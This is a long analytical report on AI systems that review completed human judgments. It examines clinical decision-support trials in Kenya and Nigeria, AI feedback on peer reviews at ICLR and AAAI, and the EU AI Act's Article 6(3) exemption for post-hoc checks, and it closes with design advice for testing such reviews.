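OpenAI, whose model AI Consult uses, paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. Penda staff co-wrote the paper. Random assignment, blind ratings and the software's automatic recording of the colours limit how far this could have affected the results. Choices about which results to emphasise are harder to guard against, so a second study with different funding was especially valuable.

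### The 2026 trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported that study in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop AI Consult but had no role in the trial, according to the paper's statement of interests. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

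Six Kenyan family physicians rated notes from 2,000 visits. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* confirms that they did not know which officers had used the AI. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74 percent higher for the diagnosis, 71 percent higher for the treatment plan and 68 percent higher for completeness. These results agree with the earlier study and are stronger evidence because OpenAI did not choose the raters.

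The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death, emergency care and return visits for unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds were 23 percent lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

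NPR described this as a 23 percent decrease that was not statistically significant. That fairly describes the adjusted figure, but the raw count was slightly higher with the AI. Adjustment was reasonable because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw officers with AI Consult and 401 saw officers without it. Still, a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

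The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 percent, but could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Many primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does, which also makes a benefit harder to detect. The results therefore make a large benefit unlikely, but they don't show that the review had no effect on patients.

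Agweyu and colleagues found few visible changes in what officers did to match the higher ratings. They found no significant difference in whether officers used antibiotics correctly, treated high blood pressure or recognised malnutrition in children, though some of these comparisons involved fewer than 200 patients in each group. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that each patient's AI checks cost.

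The two studies tested almost the same software under different conditions. In the trial, researchers added no incentives to follow the alerts, although Penda's usual audits and feedback continued. AI Consult was off for the comparison group instead of running in shadow mode. Enrolment began four days after the earlier study ended, and many of the same officers probably took part. If officers had formed lasting habits from the alerts, some would have brought them into the new comparison group, which would make the AI look less useful than it was.

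### When the whole plan came first

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health workers at two clinics in the city of Kano, Nigeria. It is a clearer case of AI reviewing a completed judgment, and it also gives a reason to be careful about ratings of notes. A worker examined each patient and wrote a full care plan before seeing any AI output. A language model then commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A physician later examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so neither version of the plan affected anyone's care.

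Across 660 patients, the workers changed their choice of tests for 33 percent, their diagnoses for 41 percent and their prescriptions for 54 percent. They had been trained to treat the AI's feedback as possibly wrong and to accept only advice they agreed with. Recording an entire plan first did not stop them from revising it. They may have revised more readily because no patient would receive the plan. Some of the changes may also not be due to the AI, because no workers took a second look at their plans without its feedback.

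Workers said the feedback had helped them provide better care in 95 percent of cases, but physicians who had examined the same patients found errors in 64 percent of the original plans and about 63 percent of the revised ones. The physicians did not know which version was which.

Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic doctors to compare the plans for 59 of the patients, none of whom these doctors had met. In their ratings, the share of plans with an error fell by about 16 percentage points after AI feedback. In the ratings of the physicians who had examined the same patients, it fell by only about 4 points, which could be chance. The two groups seemed to differ mainly over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more care. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians in the clinic may have known that those patients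 were unlikely to keep up more aggressive treatment.

Laboratory tests gave a more objective check. After the feedback, workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They were no better at ordering tests for the patients who had these conditions.

Both studies at Penda measured quality mainly by having doctors read notes. A doctor reading a note can tell whether the plan is thorough and fits the recorded symptoms, but not whether the clinician missed a symptom. AI Consult works from the same notes, so it is likely to improve the things those doctors can assess. The Nigerian result suggests that an organisation should not judge an AI review by the quality of the records alone. It doesn't prove that the gains at Penda were only in the notes, since the Nigerian workers had less training and used different software.

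### Which advice clinicians followed

The freedom to reject advice protects a decision only if people reject the bad advice. In the *Nature Medicine* trial, the expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 19.5 percent of the alerts, partially followed 57.3 percent, and did not follow 23.2 percent. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28.4 percent of cases.

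These figures measure how often the final notes agreed with the alert. The trial kept no shadow log, so the figures can't show how often the alert changed the notes.

In Nigeria, the AI made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and workers followed about a third of them. For tests and prescriptions, its recommendations were about as likely to move a worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that moved their plan closer to the physician's.

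An older version of AI Consult, which ran only when an officer clicked a button, produced a more worrying result. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians compared 1,469 records from 2024 before and after the officer asked for advice. Officers changed nothing in response to the AI in 62 percent of cases. By the researchers' count, officers followed 22 percent of the beneficial advice but 58 percent of the harmful advice (67 of 115 cases).

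That contrast probably exaggerates how readily officers accepted bad advice. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the most serious cases, many were judgment calls, and in most of them the AI had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer who kept the mistake would count as having followed harmful advice, despite changing nothing. The AI's approval may still have done harm by making the officer less likely to reconsider. A comparison group in shadow mode would have shown how often officers kept such mistakes when no AI had approved them.

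## Reviewers of scientific papers who receive AI feedback

Reviewers who have submitted a report on a scientific paper have already recorded a verdict and their reasons for it, but they can usually still edit them. In autumn 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, had an AI system comment on about 19,000 such reports. Reviewers could ignore the comments. Many rewrote parts of their reports, but their scores changed very little on average.

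AI may have shaped some of these judgments before they were completed. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that 10.6 percent of ICLR's reviewers had used language models to help write their reviews the year before. For judgments made without AI, the trial is a close test of advisory AI review after the judgment is complete.

### How ICLR produced the feedback

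ICLR reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses, ask the authors questions, and score the paper on several scales. Before reviewing began, the organisers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. They selected no reviews for feedback in the first group, a random half in the second, and all in the third.

An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected report, software sent the report and the paper's text, but not the scores, to a chain of five language models. Two models separately picked out comments that needed work, a third merged their lists, a fourth removed errors and trivial points, and a fifth formatted the result. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The designers did not want it to suggest new criticisms, and they instructed it to ignore any comment about a score.

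Four automatic tests then blocked feedback that only praised the reviewer, addressed the authors by mistake, repeated what the reviewer had written or was badly formatted. If the feedback failed, the system generated it once more, and sent none if that failed too. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see the feedback, so it was hidden from the area chairs, who weigh the reviews of each paper.

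The organisers selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews, and 18,946 of those received feedback, usually three or four comments. The other 3,521 selected reviews received none, because the system found nothing to improve in 2,692 of them and its feedback on the remaining 829 failed the tests.

### How many reviewers revised

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6 percent edited their reports, compared with 9.4 percent of the control group. This comparison may be biased because it leaves out the selected reviews that got no feedback, most of which were already well written. But even if none of those reviewers had edited anything, 22 percent of the whole selected group would have done so, 13 points more than in the control group. The feedback therefore led at least one in eight selected reviewers to revise a report they had already submitted, just as people in the laboratory revised answers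 they had already recorded.

Reviewers were still selective. Those who revised their reviews adopted about two thirds of the suggestions they received, but recipients as a whole adopted fewer than one in five. These counts came from a language model, whose labels matched human labels on 92 percent of a test sample.

Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. Zou and Thakkar describe these revisions as improvements in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*. But the sample included only reviews by people who had adopted more than 60 percent of the suggestions, so we can learn little from it about the typical recipient, who changed nothing.

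The preference may also partly reflect length, since reviewers who revised after receiving feedback added 80 words on average. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding anything useful.

### Changes of wording and changes of verdict

The table compares reviews in the feedback group with those in the control group. For acceptance, it compares papers with at least one selected review with papers that had none.

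| | Feedback group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review before the authors replied | 21 | 7 |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the authors replied | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Length of the authors' reply, in words | 855 | 807 |
| Length of the reviewer's answer to that reply, in words | 116 | 110 |
| Reviewers who changed a score after the authors replied | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

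Before the authors replied, the feedback led only about six more reviewers in every 1,000 to change a score. Average scores did not change significantly more in the feedback group than in the control group, either then or later. Reviewers who edited their reports tended to lower their score for the paper's soundness and raise their stated confidence, but they had chosen to revise, so the feedback may not have caused these changes.

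Reviewers' accounts are consistent with this. One respondent to the survey in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Others left their reports unchanged because the suggestions seemed redundant or concerned only their phrasing. The survey is weak evidence of how often reviewers revised their reports, since 29 of its 51 respondents said they had, about twice the rate in the trial.

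The small effect on scores is unsurprising, because the system was not given scores and almost never told reviewers they were wrong. It could point out a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the passage that proved it. An AI that argued a weakness was too minor to justify rejection might well have changed more verdicts.

When reviewers change their wording, they can also change what they ask for. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Another reviewer had complained that a paper tested only image classification. The AI suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word.

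Such edits could later affect the verdict if clearer criticism helps authors write a more convincing reply. Authors wrote replies that were 6 percent longer, though they also had more text to answer.

The feedback may have affected decisions even though the difference in acceptance was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95 percent range from 0.3 percentage points lower to 3.3 points higher with feedback. If the observed difference of 1.5 points were real, about 115 of the 7,700 papers in the feedback group would have been accepted because of the feedback.

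### AI reviews beside human ones

A year later, another large conference had an AI review the papers themselves. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes this pilot at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation. At least two people also reviewed each paper in the first phase. Senior committee members then read the human and AI reviews and decided which papers should go on to a second phase, where more people reviewed them.

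The reviewers seem to have seen the AI review only after submitting their own. They received a survey about each review when the reviews became available to them. For papers rejected in the first phase, this happened when the conference released its decisions. That was too late for reviewers to change anything, but the AI review could already have influenced the senior members who rejected those papers. For papers in the second phase, reviewers received the survey when the authors' reply period began, before the reviewers' discussion, so the AI review could still have changed their verdicts.

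Biswas and colleagues do not report measuring whether the AI reviews influenced people's judgments of the papers. Every paper in full review got an AI review, so there was no comparison group. In the survey, 13.8 percent of responses from reviewers and senior members agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6 percent disagreed. These responses are opinions, and people can be wrong about whether they were influenced, as participants in the moving-dot experiment were.

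Comparing reviewers' scores before and after they saw the AI review would not have isolated its effect either, because the authors' replies and the other human reviews could also have changed the scores. The organisers could have hidden the AI reviews of a random tenth of the papers until after the final decisions and compared how scores changed in the two groups.

Any influence might have improved the reviewers' judgments. When researchers planted errors in published papers, the AAAI system found 64 percent of the errors, while a language model given a single prompt found 43 percent.

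### Whether reviewers become more alike

Conferences ask several people to review each paper partly because one may notice what another misses. That benefit shrinks if they make the same mistakes. Suppose n reviewers are equally accurate and the errors in their scores have a correlation of ρ with one another. The average of their scores is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Four reviewers are worth about 3.1 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, but only 1.6 if it is 0.5. AI feedback could raise ρ without changing the average score, so the stable averages at ICLR don't settle the question.

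*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* reports a small trial in which four people who received the same AI-written critique all gave a paper 5 or 6, while the four original reviewers' scores ranged from 3 to 8. The narrower range might reflect convergence, but randomly splitting the eight scores into two groups of four would put both the 3 and the 8 in the original reviewers' group about 21 percent of the time. The trial also covered only one paper, which the researchers chose because it was borderline.

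Even if the narrower range wasn't due to chance, the AI may not have caused it. All four people read the same critique, and only two also looked at the paper. A shared critique written by a human might have brought their ratings just as close together.

A proper test would randomly assign many papers to have either all or none of their reviewers receive AI feedback. Researchers would then compare the two groups on how far apart each paper's final scores are and how many criticisms its reviewers share. Reviewers may agree more because they all found the same real error, so planting errors in the papers would help show whether greater agreement was a loss.

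ICLR's trial already has the groups needed for most of this test. For about 3,850 papers the organisers selected every review for feedback, and for about as many they selected none. Thakkar and colleagues compared the groups' average outcomes but did not report whether reviews of the same paper became more alike.

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) offers a way to measure how much criticism two reviews share. A language model lists the problems each review raises and matches those that are the same. The overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises eight problems, another raises five, and they share one, the overlap is 20 percent.

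Gusev's figures show no jump in overlap between reviews in 2025, the year of the ICLR trial. Two reviews of the same paper shared an average of 0.45 problems that year, compared with 0.42 in 2024 and 0.49 in 2023. That makes a large effect less likely, but a modest one could easily be hidden, because only some reviews received feedback and most recipients did not revise.

Between ICLR's 2026 and 2027 conferences, average overlap rose from 12.0 to 21.3 percent, and the number of new problems added by a third review fell from 6.12 to 5.46. Across the two years, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs on the same paper. Similar writing style explains little of this, because overlap rose by only 0.9 points when a language model rewrote old human reviews from outlines of their points.

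These figures are about reviewers who probably used AI while writing, whereas the ICLR trial gave reviewers feedback after they had written their reviews. The figures also don't prove that AI caused the rise in overlap. Reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't, and overlap rose from 10.8 to 14.5 percent even between unflagged reviews, though some of those reviewers may have used AI without leaving detectable traces.

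*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports that reviews written with AI help give middling scores more often than fully human ones. If the AI causes this, scores for the same paper would tend to move closer together. But cautious reviewers might also be more likely to use AI help.

### Later trials at other venues

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran a randomised trial of AI help during reviewing, rather than AI feedback on completed reviews. Kim and colleagues assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. On 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.002 on a six-point scale.

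The two groups' use of AI differed less than the policies did. A detector classified only 48 percent of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35 percent under the permissive policy. The comparison of average scores also does not show whether reviewers with AI help agreed more with one another.

Kim and colleagues list several newer projects. NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, is randomly assigning volunteers to review without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has evaluated several AI reviewers and is introducing one to check whether papers' claims are sound. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, shows AI reviews only to authors, and only after they have replied to the human reviewers. This is close to shadow mode for the reviewers. Their reports could serve as a baseline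 if the conference later shows them the AI reviews.

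## The EU rule for AI that checks completed human assessments

The European Union's AI Act places strict duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk, which normally include software that grades exams or assesses welfare claims. But a developer may be able to claim an exemption if the software only checks decisions that people have already made. Lawmakers justified this partly by arguing that a check carries less risk when it follows a completed human assessment. Under the exemption, a check can still change a decision if a person properly reviews the case first. However, nobody has to measure whether the check changes how people make their initial judgments.

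### What high-risk classification means

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose. AI in a product such as a medical device is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess that product. Annex III lists the purposes that can make a system high-risk. They fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The listed purposes include evaluating what students have learned, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, monitoring workers' performance and assisting judges.

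High-risk systems are legal, but their provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, must manage its risks, make sure it is accurate and design it so that people can oversee it. Some organisations that use such a system must also assess its impact on fundamental rights before they start. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, was collecting comments on a template for that assessment in November 2026. An exempt AI checker avoids all of these duties, so the exemption matters to both sellers and buyers.

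### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies if its provider intends it to do any of the following:

- (a) perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
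- (b) improve the result of something that a person has already completed
- (c) detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, as long as it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review
- (d) prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing files

The exemption applies only to Annex III systems. A medical AI that is high-risk under the product rules doesn't qualify, even if it only comments on finished notes.

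Points (b) and (c) concern post-hoc review. *Recital 53*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the reasons for them. It describes software that improves finished work, for example by making a document's language more professional, as "only an additional layer to a human activity". Its example for point (c) is software that compares a teacher's finished grades with the teacher's usual pattern and flags possible inconsistencies. If essays of a certain standard have usually earned 14 out of 20 and three get 9, the software would flag them.

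According to the recital, a system has no material influence if it doesn't affect "the substance, and thereby the outcome" of a decision. Those words could cover a check's effect on a teacher who grades differently from the start because the check will follow. But the recital's reasoning about point (c) starts from a completed assessment, so it doesn't address that possibility.

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on how Article 6 works in practice, but the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May. Public consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *Artificial intelligence*. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have adopted one by early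 December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Regulators will probably still use them as a starting point.

Article 6(3) leaves some doubt about whether a provider that meets one of the four conditions must also show that its system has no material influence. In the draft, the European Commission says that no separate risk assessment is necessary, even though some risk might remain. It adds that regulators should read the conditions narrowly and in light of the requirement not to influence outcomes. It links the conditions to that requirement by explaining that a system that meets one of them "typically does not materially influence" the outcome. The Commission bases this claim about how people behave on the wording of the Act, not on studies.

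### What counts as improving finished work

To qualify under point (b), the AI must improve the result of an activity that a person has already completed. The European Commission stresses that lawmakers deliberately wrote "improve" and not "review". An improvement may verify or refine the result, but it should not reverse it or change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. Software that checks a decision and offers a substantially different one therefore doesn't qualify.

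The Commission also lists systems that do qualify, including quality-assurance software that flags errors or contradictions in finished work. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on changing anyone's position. For example, the US disability agency's software compares the age rule that a judge cited with the claimant's date of birth. An EU agency could fairly call a similar check quality assurance, yet correcting the error might give the claimant a benefit that the judge had refused. Point (b) therefore either excludes every check whose flags can change an outcome, including many of the most useful ones, or lets exempt systems change people's legal and economic position.

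In another of the Commission's examples, a person supervising an online exam suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to confirm or reject the suspicion. The system analyses the student's behaviour, such as keystrokes and mouse movements, and reports that it is consistent with cheating. The supervisor may then start a formal investigation. The Commission classifies this as improving the result of a completed activity, but a suspicion is hardly a completed judgment. The supervisor has not yet decided what to do, and the AI's report can still affect that decision.

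### Comparing a decision with earlier ones

Point (c) gives the AI a larger role. The European Commission accepts that a comparison with earlier decisions may lead a person to change or even replace the original assessment, within these limits:

- The person must have completed every necessary step of the original assessment.
- The AI may only compare the result with earlier decisions. It may not work out criteria from those decisions and use them to propose a new result.
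- Nothing may change without a proper human review, which must be "meaningful and comprehensive". The reviewer has to consider the AI's output together with what the original assessor considered, so the system should explain each discrepancy as well as flag it.

The Commission also wants "decision-making pattern" to be read narrowly. It means a trend, based on past data, in how people decide a specific kind of question over time.

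In the Commission's version of the grading example, a human assessor investigates the flagged grades and may adjust them. The Commission still concludes that the system is not meant to influence a completed assessment. This makes sense only if "influence" means influence that bypasses human review. So point (c) allows a check to lead to a different result, as long as a person properly reviews the case first.

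The Commission states that a provider can't make a high-risk system exempt simply by requiring human involvement. An organisation that claims an exemption because its staff make every decision would still have to show that the software meets one of the four conditions.

The quality of the human review matters because an unusual decision isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose a benefits office grants or refuses 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong. Sixty of the errors follow an old habit of the office, so software that looks for departures from past decisions misses them. It flags the other 40, along with 60 unusual but correct decisions. A reviewer who can tell the two apart corrects the 40 errors, which leaves 60. A reviewer who reverses half of the flagged decisions, right or wrong, corrects 20 errors and creates 30, which leaves 110. In both cases the office keeps its old habit, and the software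 flags staff who break with it.

The Commission doesn't require the reviewer to be a different person from the original assessor. In its example of a check on officials' decisions about who is eligible for a benefit or service, either the assessor or a quality controller can judge whether a discrepancy matters. Its description of a proper review also doesn't require the reviewer to form an opinion before seeing the flag. The firearms study of blind verification suggests that a reviewer who sees the flag first may be less independent than the word "proper" implies.

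### When a check becomes profiling

A system whose use is on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even when it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, health, economic situation or behaviour. The European Commission explains that simply classifying people by age, sex or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any judgement or prediction about them.

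In the Commission's example, an AI system looks for departures from an employer's past hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The comparison alone could qualify for the exemption under point (c), but evaluating the recruiters is profiling, which rules it out. The check on eligibility decisions can be exempt as long as it does not evaluate staff performance, for instance for annual appraisals.

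These rules restrict using an exempt check to appraise workers. Using AI to monitor and evaluate workers' performance is also a separate high-risk use. If a school bought an exempt grading checker and then used it to appraise teachers, the school could take on the provider's duties, because the Act imposes them on anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

It may still be difficult to compare someone's decisions without evaluating the person. Software that learns one teacher's grading habits and counts departures from them produces something close to a performance record, even if the head teacher never looks at it. The exam supervisor's tool is harder to defend because it evaluates a student's behaviour for signs of cheating, which seems to fit the Commission's description of profiling.

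Checks can also profile the people the decisions are about. If an EU agency used a tool like the one at New Zealand's injury insurer for public benefits, the tool would probably be high-risk because it evaluates claimants' health, even if staff carefully reviewed the claims it selected.

### What providers do not have to measure

Classification depends on a system's intended purpose. The European Commission explains that this is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider assesses its own system before putting it on the market and has to write down what the system is for, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which condition it meets and why it doesn't profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. Regulators can ask to see the assessment, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider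 that misclassified a system to avoid them.

None of these steps requires anyone to measure whether the check changes how people judge. The table shows how point (c) and the draft guidelines deal with each way a later review can have an effect.

| Possible effect | Treatment under point (c) |
|---|---|
| Someone changes a completed judgment after a flag (revision) | Allowed after proper human review |
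| People judge differently because a check may follow (anticipation) | No specific test |
| Earlier flags change how people judge later cases (carry-over) | No specific test |
| Flags determine which cases get a second look (selection) | Allowed, and part of the Commission's grading example |
| Managers use the flags to assess staff (appraisal) | Likely to make the system high-risk |

The research suggests that AI review can substantially affect people's first judgments, both because they expect the review and because earlier AI answers influence their later ones. Tennis umpires' first calls and Kenyan clinicians' first entries both changed under review, and people in a laboratory study drifted towards a biased AI's answers even though they always answered first. People don't reliably filter out bad AI advice either, since health workers in Nigeria were only slightly better than chance at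 picking out the AI's helpful recommendations. But these studies did not test a grading checker or an EU benefits office, and scientific reviewers who received AI feedback barely changed their scores. The evidence shows that it's unsafe to assume a later check has no influence, but not that every exempt system has a large or harmful effect.

### The case for the exemption

The main argument for the exemption is proportionality. Without the exemption, software that looks for inconsistent grades would have to meet the same requirements as software that sets grades. Some schools might then decide not to check at all, and students with equally good essays would continue to receive different marks. That is unfair, and a teacher who graded the essays weeks apart may not notice the difference. Exempt systems also remain subject to other laws, including the EU's data protection rules.

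The exemption also encourages a sensible design by placing fewer duties on software that waits for a person to record a decision. Such software probably leaves more of that person's judgment intact than software that gives its answer first, as the experiment with veterinary radiologists suggested.

A rule that exempted only checks with no influence would favour checks that correct nothing, so lawmakers were right to let a flag lead to a change after proper human review. I think point (c) is easier to defend by arguing that this kind of influence is usually acceptable than by arguing that it doesn't happen. But that defence depends on people reviewing the flagged cases well, which providers don't have to show.

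### Warnings to judges in Chinese courts

Some Chinese courts use a similar comparison but put much more pressure on judges. According to Luo, a judge whose draft sets off an alert must justify the departure to the court's leadership. The warnings that The Diplomat described in 2019 would have gone to the judge's superiors and could have led to supervision.

These systems would probably not qualify for the EU exemption, although they resemble the checks in point (c) because they compare a human decision with a past pattern and leave the final decision to people. A draft judgment that the judge still has to finalise is not a completed assessment. The judge has also searched through cases that an algorithm selected. If the search tool and the alert formed parts of one system, the European Commission would assess them together, and would refuse the exemption if their combined output materially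 influenced individual decisions. Using the alerts to supervise judges would also come close to evaluating staff performance.

Judges who follow the pattern apparently don't have to explain themselves. A judge who only slightly prefers an unusual sentence may decide it isn't worth defending to the leadership. This could push doubtful cases towards the usual sentence even if the leadership approved every departure judges requested.

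An organisation in the EU could create similar pressure by making staff explain why they kept a flagged decision but not why they changed one. The Commission's description of a proper review doesn't clearly prevent this. An organisation could reduce the pressure by asking for reasons in both cases.

The two accounts explain what happens after a warning, but they do not establish how many sentences the warnings change. More uniform sentences would not prove that the warnings had an effect, because the search for similar cases could also make sentences more uniform. A court could measure the effect of the warnings by keeping the search for every case and hiding the warnings in randomly selected cases.

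### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, with the rest still in development.

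The same regulation kept the duty to register exempt systems, despite the Commission's proposal to remove it, but reduced the information providers must submit. It also requires systems already on the market before December 2027 to comply with the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore buy an AI checker in mid-2027 and use it for years outside the high-risk rules, even if the checker did not qualify for the exemption.

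Evidence about the effects of these checks could still change the law. Article 6(7) requires the Commission to delete any of the four conditions if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows this is necessary to maintain the Act's level of protection. The Commission can also add or modify conditions if similar evidence shows that some Annex III systems pose no significant risk. A trial showing that teachers grade differently when they expect a check would be relevant, but probably not enough to remove point (c), because the new grades might be fairer. The Commission would also need evidence that the change harmed students or weakened their rights.

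## How to design and test an AI review of completed judgments

An organisation can measure whether an AI review changes people's first judgments by randomly assigning staff to work with or without it, though the AI Act doesn't require anyone to do this. The organisation can also use safeguards from forensic science to limit unwanted effects. Which effects are unwanted depends on what the review is for.

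### Choosing the aim

If a benefits agency wants a record of what its judges conclude without AI, for instance to find out whether the software is good enough to rely on, it should run the review in shadow mode. This means hiding the output from everyone who decides claims for as long as the agency needs the record. Claimants gain nothing from the review during that time.

If the agency wants better final decisions, some disagreements have to reach a person who can still change the result. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a breast-screening service in Hungary that works this way. Two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. If they decide not to call the woman back but the software flags her mammogram, another person reviews the images and makes the final decision, so the first two readers don't have to revise anything.

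An agency that wants to train its staff has to show them the AI's output, unlike in shadow mode, because the output has to change their later judgments. Judges learn most from seeing their own cases, preferably with good evidence of who was right. But after that, the agency can't treat their decisions as a record of what people would have concluded without AI.

The same judges therefore can't serve all three aims at once. A large agency could keep some judges out of the review and use only their decisions to test the software, while the others receive feedback.

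### One benefits decision from start to finish

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury claims a disability benefit, and the agency mainly wants the final decision to be right. A judge reads the file and refuses the claim because the medical reports suggest the worker could do a desk job. The judge records the refusal, the reasons and a confidence of 70 percent.

The form should also let the judge record that the file doesn't support a decision either way. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, the option of consulting an AI nearly eliminated such answers even when money was at stake. The judge should state their confidence before receiving any feedback, which could distort it. Dror and colleagues point out that a laboratory with such ratings can compare how often examiners change confident judgments with how often they change tentative ones.

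The system then locks this version. The judge can add a second version, but nobody can overwrite the first. Ideally, the judge adds any second version before the agency tells the claimant the result, since the Kenyan clinicians were uncomfortable about reversing what they had already told patients.

Locking the first judgment preserves it but doesn't stop the judge from later reaching a different one. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants judged the manner of a gunshot death, such as suicide or homicide. Those who saw the autopsy findings first changed their conclusions to fit other information about the case, and the order in which participants saw the information made little difference to their final conclusions. Some of those changes may have been right, because an autopsy alone often can't distinguish suicide from homicide.

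Next, the AI reads the claim file without the judge's decision and gives its own answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors' answers had turned up in the AI's list when the AI could read them. The AI can't do some useful checks without seeing the decision, such as the one for misapplied age rules, but the agency can run those separately after the AI's answer is recorded. In this case the AI recommends granting the claim, because a specialist's letter near the end of the file says that the claimant can't sit for more than 20 minutes.

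Only a case manager sees this output. If the AI had agreed with the judge, the decision would normally have gone out unchanged. Since it disagreed, the case manager sends the file to a second judge, who knows neither verdict. Fingerprint laboratories can hide a computer's ranking of candidates from examiners in much the same way. Quigley-McBride and colleagues thought that other forensic software probably influences examiners as the ranking does, but noted that nobody had tested this.

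As in blind verification, the second judge should not see the first judge's conclusion. Direct evidence also supports hiding the AI's conclusion. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* found that people thought two faces looked more alike when told that software had found a close match, even though the match scores were assigned at random.

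The second judge may guess that the first judge and the AI disagreed. This matters little if the agency checks both grants and refusals, because the second judge still can't tell which of them favored granting the claim. If the agency checks only refusals, the second judge will know that a colleague refused the claim and the AI disagreed. The case manager can prevent this by mixing in claims on which the first judge and the AI agreed. Reviewing those claims may also reveal mistakes that both made.

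A second judge doesn't automatically improve the decisions. In the earlier labelling example, people were right in 180 (69 percent) of their 260 disagreements with the AI. A second person who settled all 260 would have to be right more often than that to improve on the first answers. At 90 percent accuracy, 54 more answers would be correct, but at 60 percent, 24 fewer would be. Disputed cases are often difficult, so an agency shouldn't assume that its staff will be as accurate on them as they usually are.

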